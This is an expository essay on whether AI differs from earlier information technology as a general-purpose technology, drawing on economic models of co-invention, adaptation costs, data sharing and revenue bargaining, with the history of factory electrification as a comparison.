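# Why AI differs from earlier information technology as a general-purpose technology

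## The general-purpose technology framework and the claim about AI

A general-purpose technology spreads across many sectors of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further invention in the sectors that use it. Economists usually count steam power, electricity and information technology as examples, and many now include artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them argue that almost any business could use earlier information technology with little adaptation, while AI brings gains only in fields that already have suitable data, expertise and working practices. If they are right, AI should raise productivity earlier in some industries than in others, and firms in the later industries will not be able to close the gap fully through their own spending.

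### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 article, *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate it as three criteria:

- Pervasiveness: most sectors come to use the technology.
- Improvement: the technology gets better over time, so its users' costs keep falling.
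- Innovation spawning: the technology makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Electricity did best on pervasiveness. It supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry in 1894, and by about 1929 it had largely finished spreading. Computing spread more slowly but did better on the other two criteria. Its price fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity, and patents and trademarks rose far more steeply during the computing era.

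Innovation spawning is central to the theory. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a loop in which an advance in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and the new applications from those industries prompt further advances in the core technology. Economists use the term co-invention for the new processes, products, skills and organisation that users must devise before they benefit from the technology. The loop also explains why economists care whether a technology is general-purpose. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while firms adopt it, and the effect fades once the market is saturated. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that a general-purpose technology keeps renewing the effect.

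Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of these three characteristics to some degree, so the criteria are more useful for ranking technologies than for classifying them. The criteria also leave out how much work each new sector, such as hospitals or steelmaking, must do to put a technology to use. That work can differ greatly between two technologies that meet all three criteria.

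Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, qualifies as a general-purpose technology. As evidence of improvement, they compare the prices and speeds of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. In 2007, $349 bought 0.3 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), while in 2024, $299 bought 15.1 teraflops. As evidence that generative AI spawns further innovation, they cite the coding assistants and software agents that companies have built on top of the models. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) reach a similar conclusion, with similar caution, in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD.

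Others are less certain that AI qualifies. *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024) observes that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow, and that AI needs some further innovations before it becomes a general-purpose technology across many sectors. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) calls the label premature and prefers to analyse AI as a large technical system. Agrawal and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that AI qualifies, but allow that it may turn out to be an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s. The label matters less than the underlying disagreement about how much invention it takes to turn a working AI technique into a useful application in, say, insurance.

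### Programmed systems and learned ones

Traditional IT, meaning databases, office software, enterprise systems and internet tools, follows instructions that programmers write. A shop's till multiplies price by quantity, adds tax and subtracts the item from stock. These rules are the same in a pharmacy and a hardware shop, and only the price list differs.

In machine learning, a computer extracts a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Suppose a bank wants to catch fraudulent card payments. Its engineers collect past payments, each with a set of facts *x* (the amount, the place, the hour) and a known outcome *y* (fraud or not). They choose a formula *f*(*x*; *w*) that estimates the risk of fraud from the facts, where *w* is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for the weights that bring the estimates as close as possible to the known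 outcomes across all the examples. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, the formula is a network of many layers of simple units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and the training algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After training, the model uses the fixed weights to estimate the risk of each new payment, a step called inference.

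The model learns what fraud looks like from examples, so the method can handle problems for which no programmer could write the rule, but the result is only as good as the examples. If thieves in another country behave differently, the model may be wrong there even though nothing in the software has broken. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. A till set up for one country also gets the tax wrong in another, but its owner can see why and change one setting.

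The bank's system is a predictive model, which estimates one kind of outcome. Agrawal and colleagues treat AI in general as a fall in the cost of prediction. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as how risky an insurance applicant is or which product a shopper will buy. A general language model also relies on prediction, since developers train it to choose the next word. But they train it on so much varied text that it can attempt many tasks on instruction, from summarising a contract to writing code. The user switches tasks by changing the instruction, not the model's weights.

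Developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a broad base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a narrower collection, such as the large set of radiological images the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as an example. System integration connects the model to filters, web access, databases and other software. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so a firm that wants a customer-service assistant will normally start from another company's model. The firm's own work is adaptation, which means fitting a technology to one place by supplying data, retraining where necessary, connecting systems, checking results and changing procedures.

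### The claim about AI

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, accept that both AI and traditional IT often count as general-purpose technologies, but argue that the two differ in what they need from outside the firm. In their account, traditional IT systems "can often be deployed with minimal adaptation across industries", and their main outside complement was infrastructure, especially internet bandwidth. (Two things are complements when having more of one raises the return to the other.) A firm in a well-connected region got more out of its computers, whatever its industry.

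AI depends instead on the domain, a field of activity with its own data, rules and expertise, such as radiology or credit scoring. According to Zeng and colleagues, a domain has to provide its own rich data, people with deep knowledge of the industry, repeated refinement of models using feedback from the field, and often technical standards that develop alongside. They call how far a field has already combined with AI its "domain AI readiness" and measure it from patents.

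Their main illustration comes from retailing, where shops installed inventory and point-of-sale systems rapidly but took years to accumulate data and refine models for recommendation and personalisation. Because both kinds of system belong to the same industry, the comparison shows only that a learned system takes longer to build than a programmed one. To support the claim, it would have to show that programmed systems move more easily than learned ones between industries, such as from retailing to hospitals.

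The obstacles to AI differ across the paper's other examples. In credit scoring, regulators demand transparency and fairness. Self-driving cars had to wait for better sensors and systems engineering, and content moderation still needs human reviewers because errors persist. Each obstacle depends on the domain, but only the errors in content moderation follow directly from using a learned system. A bank's ordinary software, for example, also has to satisfy regulators.

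The claim is also a matter of degree. Zeng and colleagues cite a long literature in which firms benefited from IT only alongside new management practices, decentralised decisions and retrained staff. Those complements lie inside the firm, whereas the paper's contrast between IT and AI concerns complements outside it, so "minimal adaptation" cannot mean that firms found computers easy to use well. The paper defines AI as machine learning that generates predictions, and its company data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The claim was therefore developed around predictive models, and general language models challenge it in ways that its evidence could not capture.

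### Technique, trained system and value

A claim that AI does or does not transfer between industries can be about the technique, the trained system or the value. The technique transfers if the same learning algorithm works in many fields. The trained system transfers if the same model, weights included, works in a new setting. The value transfers if organisations there earn a comparable return. In the notation of the fraud example, the technique is the form of *f* and the method of searching for *w*, the trained system is *f* with a particular *w*, and the value is what an organisation gains by acting on the output.

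The three do not occur together in recommendation software. According to *NineRec* (2023), ID-based collaborative filtering had dominated the field for over ten years. Each user and each item gets an identification number, and training assigns a list of weights to each number. To estimate how much a user will like an item, the system combines their two lists, in the simplest version by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The method requires no knowledge of what the items are, so advertisers, online shops, search engines and streaming services can and do use it.

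A trained recommender that relies on platform-specific IDs, however, does not transfer easily. User 4,071 on one platform is a different person, or nobody, on another, so the weights learned for that number are useless there. *Multi-Modality is All You Need for Transferable Recommender Systems* (2023) describes moving what such a recommender has learned to another platform as "almost impossible". For example, TikTok and YouTube generally do not share user and video IDs, so a single pre-trained recommender of this type cannot readily serve both (*An Image Dataset for Benchmarking Recommender Systems with Raw Pixels*, 2023).

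Researchers have since found ways around the obstacle. The method in *Inductive Transfer Learning for Graph-Based Recommenders* (2025) learns from the pattern of links between users and items and ignores their identities. It performs competitively on platforms absent from its training data, and improves after fine-tuning on a little local data. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) presents "semantic IDs", which replace arbitrary numbers with codes whose structure is shared across domains. *Breaking the Information Silo* (2026) reports tests of transfer among Amazon Books, the book-review site Goodreads and the video-game store Steam. Distant pairs, such as games and books, did not systematically do worse than close ones. Success depended mainly on how dense the receiving platform's own records of users and items were. These tests support the intuition behind the claim about AI that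 local data matter a great deal, but in this case not the intuition that the distance between subjects matters too.

Even if a recommender system transferred perfectly to another business, its return would not. A shop with forty products gains little from ranking them. Google, Facebook and Amazon gained a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues report Bresnahan's explanation that these companies already had the data tools and could rearrange their workflows around predictions. Financial firms that used AI to detect fraud got better at detecting it but otherwise operated much as before.

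A medical case that Agrawal and colleagues work through shows how a model's value can be lost even in the hospital where it was trained. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on 246,265 emergency visits at one large hospital, and it predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors did. Doctors who suspect a heart attack can order a stress test, at about $4,000, or send the patient straight to catheterisation, at about $28,000, in which a cardiologist guides an instrument into the coronary arteries and can treat a blockage. Agrawal and colleagues assign purely illustrative payoffs to the doctor and the hospital's administrator. For a patient with a 15 per cent risk, both prefer to begin with the stress test. At 50 per cent the doctor still prefers the test, but the administrator would rather go straight to catheterisation. Better predictions move patients out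 of the range where the two agree, and an administrator who foresees the conflict may decide against installing the model. Two hospitals could therefore run the same software with the same accuracy and benefit from it quite differently, depending on who makes which decisions.

Each of these needs different evidence. Patents and job postings show how many fields use the technique and which skills employers want alongside it. Finding AI patents in every field is compatible with the claim, and Zeng and colleagues note that image recognition is used in both cancer scans and surveillance cameras. To test whether a trained system transfers, researchers take a predictive model built at one hospital or company and run it at another. General language models need a different test because one set of weights is already used in many industries. Researchers add specialised training or documents and measure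 how much the model improves. Evidence on value comes from company accounts, compared across industries, and from records of what firms had to do to install AI. However heavily AI depends on its domain, it differs from traditional IT only if traditional IT depended on its domain less, so the claim also needs a historical comparison with what firms had to do to adopt computers, the internet and, before them, electricity.

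## What economic theory says about adapting a widely useful technology

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 model, a widely useful technology raises growth only as fast as the industries that use it invent applications for it, and an ordinary market gives everyone involved too little reason to invent. The model applies to steam engines and semiconductors as well as AI, so the need for adaptation does not by itself set AI apart. AI would differ in this respect only if it made adaptation more expensive, or more unequal between industries, than earlier technologies did.

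### The 1995 model

The model has one sector that produces the technology, such as semiconductor makers, and several that use it, such as makers of radios and computers. The producer chooses the technology's quality, *z*, and sells the technology at a price, *w*. Each using sector chooses how much to invent, which determines the technical level, *T*, of its own products. Its return, π(*w*, *z*, *T*), rises with the technology's quality and with its own inventions, and it pays for those inventions itself.

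Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument depends on one assumption, which they call innovational complementarity, that a higher *z* raises the return to a higher *T* and vice versa. For example, a faster chip makes writing software for it more worthwhile, and better software makes buyers willing to pay more for a faster chip.

Given the quality on offer, each user invents until a little more invention would cost as much as it brings in. The producer improves quality in the same way, given the demand from all its users. The market settles when neither side would gain by changing what it does. Since each side does more when it expects more of the other, the market can also settle at a poor outcome, in which each side does little because it correctly expects little of the other.

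An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the loss can be. Suppose two sectors use the technology, which creates value *z* × (7 + *T*) in each, where *z* is the technology's quality and *T* is the sector's level of invention. Each user pays *T*²/2, the producer pays 2*z*², and producer and user split the value equally. Each user then chooses *T* = *z*/2 and the producer chooses *z* = (7 + *T*)/4, which gives *z* = 2 and *T* = 1. Total value minus all costs is 23. A planner maximizing that total would choose *z* = 7 and *T* = 7, and reach 49.

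Part of the gap comes from a spillover between the producer and its users. When a user invents something, half of the extra value goes to the producer, so the user invents too little. The producer invents too little for the same reason. Changing the split does not fix this, because each side would invent the right amount only if it kept all the extra value. In the example, even the best split yields only about 27.5.

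The other spillover is among the users. If a third sector identical to the first two adopts the technology, the producer's market grows and it raises quality from 2 to about 3.2. Each existing user's profit then rises from 7.5 to about 12.6. The newcomer ignores that gain when deciding whether to adopt, so too few sectors adopt. An industry that finds the technology hard to use therefore slows the technology's improvement for all the others.

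Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe innovation in a widely useful technology and its applications as "too little, too late". It comes late because users must decide what to invent before they know what the next version of the technology will do, while the producer must design that version before it knows what users will invent. Poor forecasts on either side slow both. A large buyer with predictable needs can overcome this problem, as American military and space agencies did for early semiconductors.

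In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) model an economy whose sectors differ and adopt a new technology one after another. Each adoption starts a cycle in which resources first go into developing complementary parts and output grows only afterwards. Sustained growth begins only after the whole sequence ends. Helpman and Trajtenberg use the model to explain which industries adopted the transistor early and which lagged. The theory therefore predicts uneven adoption for any general-purpose technology, so uneven adoption of AI would not be enough to show that AI is unusual.

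### Co-invention when nobody knows the uses

A single firm's decision is simpler. It adopts the technology when the benefit exceeds the price plus the cost of co-invention. Most research on adoption has focused on the cost of co-invention, which varies widely. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of the findings, large firms and firms in cities with many specialists find co-invention easier and adopt demanding technologies sooner, though even their gains can take years to appear.

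Co-invention is also hard because the people who could do it often do not know of one another. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) distinguishes a firm's technical knowledge of what it can build from its "entrepreneurial knowledge" of other firms and industries. An inventor may know how to make a new device but not who will want it. Its uses may depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, in industries the inventor has never studied.

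He expresses this as a formula. An inventor of technology A spends *r* on research and earns *V*(A) from A alone. If A can be combined with someone else's invention B, the combination is worth a further *V*(A,B), of which A's inventor gets a share λ. The inventor estimates the chance of finding such a partner as *k*, so the expected gain is *V*(A) − *r* + λ*V*(A,B)*k*. Suppose research costs 10, A alone earns 8, the combination is worth a further 20 and the inventor would get half of that. If *k* is 0.1, the expected gain is −1 and nobody invents A. Once B is on sale and others can examine it, *k* might rise to 0.6, which would raise the expected gain to 4 and make A worth inventing.

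Releasing a half-understood product therefore creates value that its maker cannot fully capture, because it shows other industries what is possible and engineers what customers want. Bresnahan argues that in the automation of office work, planned efforts to build a general technology for known uses have been rare because people lacked this knowledge.

General language models make it much easier to search for uses, because a user can test an idea without building anything first. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a transcript of a panel that the Washington think tank held in August 2024, includes an early sign of this. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board, a business research group, described a survey of office workers seven months after the release of ChatGPT. About 60 per cent had experimented with generative AI at work,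 largely on their own initiative, though the survey oversampled marketing staff, who were the keenest. She expected productivity statistics to respond only when firms rebuilt their production processes around the technology. Easy experimentation helps people learn what a model is good for, but it does much less to help firms reorganise.

### Different technologies, different benefits

A firm's decision also depends on the benefits, which Agrawal and colleagues say the literature has neglected. Steam supplied power, while the internet made communication cheaper. The internet therefore mattered most to firms with distant partners, and rural businesses readily adopted email even though they were poorly placed for complex co-invention. AI, in their account, makes prediction cheaper. When the price of an input falls, people find new uses for it, as they did for arithmetic when computers lowered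 its cost. An industry gains more from AI when more of its decisions depend on missing information and when better predictions would improve those decisions more.

The benefit a technology provides also shapes the co-invention. Predictions are useful only when they inform decisions, and organisations divide decisions among people who want different things. Agrawal and colleagues analyse this problem in the emergency department whose heart-attack model outperformed its doctors. In their illustrative figures, a healthy patient is worth $150,000 to the doctor, who also counts the cost of each procedure. The administrator earns $20,000 from each heart attack that the hospital detects, and loses $800 on a stress test and $1,500 on an unnecessary catheterisation. The stress test wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy patients and misses 5 per cent of heart attacks.

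| Predicted risk | Doctor: send home | Doctor: stress test first | Doctor: straight to catheterisation | Administrator: stress test first | Administrator: straight to catheterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $148,500 | $140,101 | $122,000 | −$892.15 | −$1,285 |
| 15% | $127,500 | $135,915 | $122,000 | $1,807.75 | $1,725 |
| 50% | $75,000 | $125,450 | $122,000 | $8,557.50 | $9,250 |
| 99% | $1,500 | $110,799 | $122,000 | $18,007.15 | $19,785 |

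The administrator's payoff from sending a patient home is zero. The doctor and the administrator agree when the risk is 15 per cent, which is roughly the risk doctors face without the model. At 50 per cent, the doctor prefers the stress test ($125,450 against $122,000), while the administrator prefers catheterisation ($9,250 against $8,557.50). At 1 per cent both would send the patient home, and at 99 per cent both would skip the stress test.

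The payoffs change linearly with risk, so the table also gives the risk at which each side switches to catheterisation, which is about 19 per cent for administrators and 62 per cent for doctors. Between those two levels, a more accurate model creates a disagreement that the hospital did not have before.

The administrator's one remedy, a blunt one, is to stop offering stress tests. A doctor whose patient has a 50 per cent risk of a heart attack would then choose catheterisation over sending the patient home. But this works only if the model has already sorted patients into clear groups. Without that sorting, a doctor who couldn't order a stress test would send home a patient with a 15 per cent risk, because the payoff is $127,500, compared with $122,000 for catheterisation, and some heart attacks would go untreated. Paying doctors to agree to skip the test wouldn't work, because at 50 per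 cent risk the hospital gains $692.50 from skipping it and the doctor loses $3,450.

Agrawal and colleagues expect this to be even harder in a real hospital. Doctors would object, regulators might step in, and the hospital might need new billing procedures or different liability protection. If the hospital gives up on the model for these reasons, the model may never get the data it needs to become accurate enough for the two sides to agree again.

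The hospital example supports the claim about AI in one respect. The obstacle comes from how medicine divides its decisions, and a credit-card company installing a fraud model would not face it. The example also shows that domain dependence need not involve data, because the hospital has an accurate model trained on its own patients. But the internet also changed who made which decisions. Insurers that sold through independent agents, for instance, adopted it more slowly than insurers that owned their agencies, because an independent agent could sell a rival's policy to a customer whom the insurer's website had attracted.

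### Why early commercial AI stayed narrow

If AI's benefits depend on reorganising decisions, firms that need little reorganisation should gain first. Bresnahan's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) explains AI's early record this way. It finds AI in large-scale use in two kinds of application: engines that match consumers to products, and user interfaces. These applications brought in hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in mass-market consumer businesses. They did not replace workers task by task, since no employee had ever chosen advertisements individually for a billion people.

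His 2024 paper adds that early users succeeded where they did not need "Digital Transformation", the rebuilding of a firm's operations around digital data. The large internet companies had been digital from the start. Every path he sees towards wider use requires that rebuilding and some new inventions. He thinks comparable uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom.

On the August 2024 panel, Bresnahan called commercial use of AI "extremely deep and extremely narrow", with stunning applications in a couple of dozen companies. He said about 6 per cent of American companies had an AI application that management knew of, and that somebody was probably experimenting with a language model in the other 94 per cent.

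He described AI so far as basically a continuation of the computer and communications revolution, and noted that even the moderately successful 6 per cent had gone through a digital transformation before AI. The 2021 chapter likewise finds no good reason to treat AI differently from other information technology in its long-run effect on the demand for labour and capital. On this account, a steelmaker struggles with AI largely because it never finished adopting computers. Zeng and colleagues would predict trouble even for a steelmaker with excellent computer systems if few people had yet combined AI with steelmaking. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing equally digital firms in different domains.

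Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, extend Bresnahan's diagnosis to generative AI. Although they stress how generic the new models are, they expect bottlenecks in agriculture, construction and financial services, caused less by the technology than by incentives and the cost of changing how organisations work. Bresnahan saw a hopeful precedent in the personal computer, which became far more valuable in the 1990s, when the graphical interface let ordinary employees use their companies' systems. Generative AI inside standard business software might do the same for firms without a large technical staff.

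### When one firm's data helps another

Unlike most of what a firm uses, data can be used by many firms at once. A set of medical records can train models at a hundred companies and remain intact, while a tonne of coal is gone once one factory burns it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a growth model on this property, which economists call nonrivalry, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Society gains from sharing data widely, but firms may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers ownership of their data can come close to the best outcome, because consumers would sell it to many buyers while weighing the loss of privacy.

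Data can be reused without being used up, but one firm's data may not be useful to another. In a simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's set-up, a firm's useful data is α times its own data plus (1 − α) times everyone else's. The weight α represents domain dependence. At α = 1, other firms' data is useless to the firm, and at lower values some of it carries over. Suppose a firm has 10 units of its own data and the rest of the economy has 1,000. With α at 0.5, the firm has 505 useful units. With α at 0.99, it has 19.9, still about twice what its own data would provide. A large enough pool of barely relevant data can therefore be worth having, which is part of the economic case for training a model on broad text before training it on specialized material such as insurance claims.

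The weight can also change as methods improve, as it did for recommenders once researchers found representations that platforms share.

Corrado argued on the panel that proprietary data slows the spread of AI. Companies can copy an AI technique at almost no cost, but a rival who wants the same result must amass the data "again and again and again". Where the data is not proprietary, she expected AI to spread very fast. If a bank refuses to share records that would help its competitor, a contract, a merger or a law could solve the problem. The obstacle in Zeng and colleagues' account is different, because a contract cannot make a bank's records useful to a hospital that has no use for them.

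An outside supplier can sometimes get round the refusal by serving many firms at once. Another panellist, Michael Rosenbaum, runs Arena Analytics, which predicts how applicants will perform in particular jobs. He said that 16 per cent of the American healthcare workforce was on its platform, and that more than 800,000 people had applied through it for jobs in senior housing between 2019 and 2023. No single care home hires enough people to gather that much data. But Arena pools data for only one kind of prediction, so its example is weak evidence on whether the same records would help a supplier predict something different, such as machine failures.

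### Bargaining between the model's maker and the firm that adapts it

Someone has to pay to adapt a general model, and the firm that builds it seldom knows the customer's field. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a generalist and a domain specialist. The two first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then pays to bring the technology to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to pay to raise it further. In the paper's opening example, the generalist gets 80 per cent of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue equals performance, the generalist collects 20 and the specialist 5.

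Solving the game backwards means working out what the specialist will do for any given offer, then what the generalist will do in anticipation, and finally which split the two would accept. The sensible agreements lie between the split the generalist likes best and the split the specialist likes best. Outside that range, both would do better with a different split.

A generalist powerful enough to dictate terms may still earn more by sharing revenue. In the quadratic-cost case of Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist pays *c*₀ times the square of the performance it builds, and the specialist pays *c*₁ times the square of the improvement it adds. If *c*₀ is 1 and *c*₁ is 0.5, the specialist can improve the technology at lower cost. A generalist that keeps all the revenue builds performance of 0.5, gets no help, and makes a profit of 0.25. If it keeps two-thirds, it builds 0.33, the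 specialist adds another 0.33, and the generalist's profit rises to 0.33. The specialist makes about 0.17. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which shares app revenue with outside developers because their apps make the phone more valuable.

The result reverses when the specialist's costs are at least as high as the generalist's. A dominant generalist then does best by keeping everything, and the specialist adds nothing. If AI is expensive to adapt in some domain, a dominant supplier has little reason to reward the adaptation. But more balanced bargaining rules give both sides a share even when their costs are very unequal.

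When a technology serves many domains, the specialists in those domains fall into three groups. Contributors invest in improving the technology, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers don't use it. Laufer and colleagues show that two facts about a domain usually determine which group its specialist joins: whether the specialist's share of revenue covers its fixed costs before any improvement, and whether a small improvement would pay for itself. For example, if a general model performs at 20, revenue equals performance, and the specialist keeps half, it starts with 10 to cover its fixed costs.

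- With no fixed costs, a specialist who must pay 2 for each further point of performance will free-ride, since each point brings in only 0.5.
- If a further point costs 0.2, the same specialist contributes.
- Now add a fixed cost of 15, for a safety certificate perhaps. The specialist starts 5 in the red and earns 0.3 on each further point. It contributes if it can add 30 points, and abstains if the improvements run out after 10.

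The last case resembles the industries that the claim about AI refers to, where a model is useless until someone has done a lot of work on it. Here a firm learns little from a small trial, because the first improvements pay for themselves whether or not the whole project will.

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 model, better general technology always raises the return to specialised invention. In Laufer and colleagues' quadratic game, the specialist's improvement is the same size however good the general model already is. Theory also permits a third possibility, that a better general model makes specialised work less valuable because it already does what the specialist would have added. If this holds for general language models, domain expertise becomes somewhat less important as they improve, and the claim about AI weakens with each new generation.

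Later work adds the commercial terms. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the provider keeps the weights on its own machines and charges separate fees for fine-tuning and use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers how open the developer chooses to make the model. Openness lowers the cost of adapting it, but resources that anyone can reuse also make it easier to move to a competitor later. Running a model makes switching harder, because the user learns which prompts and checks work with that particular family. Outsiders do adapt open models. In August 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, though this count does not show how many are in commercial use.

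Azoulay and colleagues are more worried about the balance of power. They expect a few companies to control the general models because those companies control the computing power, private data and user feedback that the models need. Newcomers would be left to build applications on top of the models, as developers do for smartphones, and the companies' tight control would give newcomers less reason to invent. The same spillover between producer and users applies here, but the companies that control the models would have nearly all the bargaining power.

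### How many sites it takes to pay for a system

In a small model, again with invented numbers, a system costs 100 to develop however many sites use it, is worth 10 to each site, and costs *a* to fit to each site. With *N* sites, total value minus total cost is *N*(10 − *a*) − 100, so the system breaks even at *N* = 100/(10 − *a*).

- If adaptation costs 2 per site, it breaks even at 12.5 sites, which in practice means 13.
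- If adaptation costs 8, it takes 50.
- If adaptation costs 10, no number of sites is enough, because each one uses up all the value it creates.

Raising the adaptation cost from 2 to 8 quadruples the number of sites needed to break even. Raising it from 8 to 10 matters far more, because adaptation then uses up the whole value. Near that point, a small difference between industries decides whether the system is worth building at all. The developer also needs more sites if it cannot collect the full gain. If it collects half, the break-even points double to 25 sites at an adaptation cost of 2 and 100 sites at a cost of 8.

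This arithmetic applies to ordinary software as well as AI. For a stock-control program, the 100 is the cost of writing it and *a* is the cost of installing it and training its users. The claim about AI is that *a* is larger for learned systems than for programmed ones and varies more between domains.

A general language model costs more to build than a specialised system but less to adapt to each site. Suppose it costs 1,000 instead of 100 but cuts adaptation from 8 to 2 per site. It then needs 125 sites to break even, against 50 for the specialised system, and becomes the better choice above 150. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives a similar condition for the supplier, in which a company trains a model when its expected margin on usage, summed over customers in many regions, covers the cost of training. Customers pay for what they use instead of paying the training cost as a lump sum, so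 a small firm can use a model it could never have built, provided its own adaptation cost is below what the model is worth to it.

Adaptation costs may also fall as others in the same domain go first. Suppose adaptation is worth 10 to each site in a domain. The first site pays 12, because it has to assemble suitable data and agree standards with a regulator, and each later site pays 2. With five sites, the total value is 50 and the total adaptation cost is 20, so the domain gains 30. Four such domains would more than cover a development cost of 100. But the first site would lose 2, and if each site waits for another to start, none does. This is the spillover among users within a single domain, and it gives a reason to expect, as Zeng and colleagues claim, that a firm's return to AI depends on what others in its field have already done. A subsidy of 2 to the first site, or a supplier willing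 to take that loss, would change the outcome.

### AI as a large technical system

All of these models separate the producer of a technology from the users who adapt it. Vannuccini and Prytkova prefer to call AI a "large technical system", which puts that separation in doubt. Historians of technology use the term for something like an electricity grid or a telephone network, in which equipment, companies, regulations and skilled people develop together and depend on one another. The historian Thomas Hughes worked out the idea for electric power. Progress in such a system is often held back by its least developed part, which may be a missing standard or a missing machine.

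AI has some of these features. Azoulay and colleagues describe generative AI as a stack, with specialised chips at the bottom, followed by data storage, general models and applications. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model depends on every layer, as well as on rules about patient records and medical liability. It may therefore be misleading to treat *a* as a one-time cost for each site. One missing component, such as a common format for medical images, could delay every hospital at once, and supplying it could cut the adaptation cost for all of them.

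The objection does not refute the 1995 model, in which each user's return already depends on choices made elsewhere. It is a stronger objection to explanations of an industry's slow progress that consider only that industry's own data and expertise. Power shortages, expensive chips or unsettled liability law can hold back many industries at once, and in company accounts these delays may look like a lack of readiness in each. However, the idea of a large technical system gives no ready way to predict which industries will gain first. The models with separate users predict that industries will gain early where adaptation costs little compared with the value of a better decision.

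## How much adaptation electricity, computers and the internet needed

Zeng and colleagues' contrast between AI and earlier technology holds only if the earlier technology spread with little adaptation, and much of it did not. American manufacturers took about forty years to get large gains from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the motors. Moving off mainframe computers was slow and costly for large companies, and costs rose at some hospitals that installed electronic medical records. Email and web browsers fit the claim much better because businesses could use them with almost no adaptation.

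### From one shaft to many motors

Before electricity, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The belts between floors ran through holes that let fire spread.

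Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, and they usually just replaced the engine with a motor. In textile mills, one large motor might turn the shafts for more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s, some firms moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors this way. A department could then work while the rest of the plant was idle. The last step was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts were no longer needed.

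The energy savings were too small to justify these changes. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so it saved less than 1 per cent of those costs. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

Firms gained more from changing the factory's layout. Without shafts, a firm could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and move one machine without stopping the others. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy equipment, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures are probably somewhat high,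 because the reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify and equipment makers used the same argument to sell motors.

According to Devine, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. The economic historian Paul David made this slow climb famous in 1990. He restated the argument and answered its critics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). He also found that the move to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, was closely associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures this surge by total factor productivity (output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital). In American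 manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. Firms had little reason to scrap a sound building full of shafts until they needed a new one. Electricity also became much cheaper for factories only after about 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace the factories' own generators. Some engineers defended group drive as late as 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with a motor in 1962.

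Even without these obstacles the gains would have come late, because, as David shows algebraically, each further shift of output to rebuilt factories raises productivity by more than the one before. Suppose an old factory uses 2 units of input for each unit of output and a rebuilt one uses 1. When rebuilt factories go from none of the industry's output to 10 per cent of it, average input falls from 2 to 1.9 and productivity rises by 5.3 per cent. When they go from 80 to 90 per cent, average input falls from 1.2 to 1.1 and productivity rises by 9.1 per cent. If adoption is fastest around the halfway mark, productivity therefore grows fastest some time after it. American factories passed the halfway mark around 1919.

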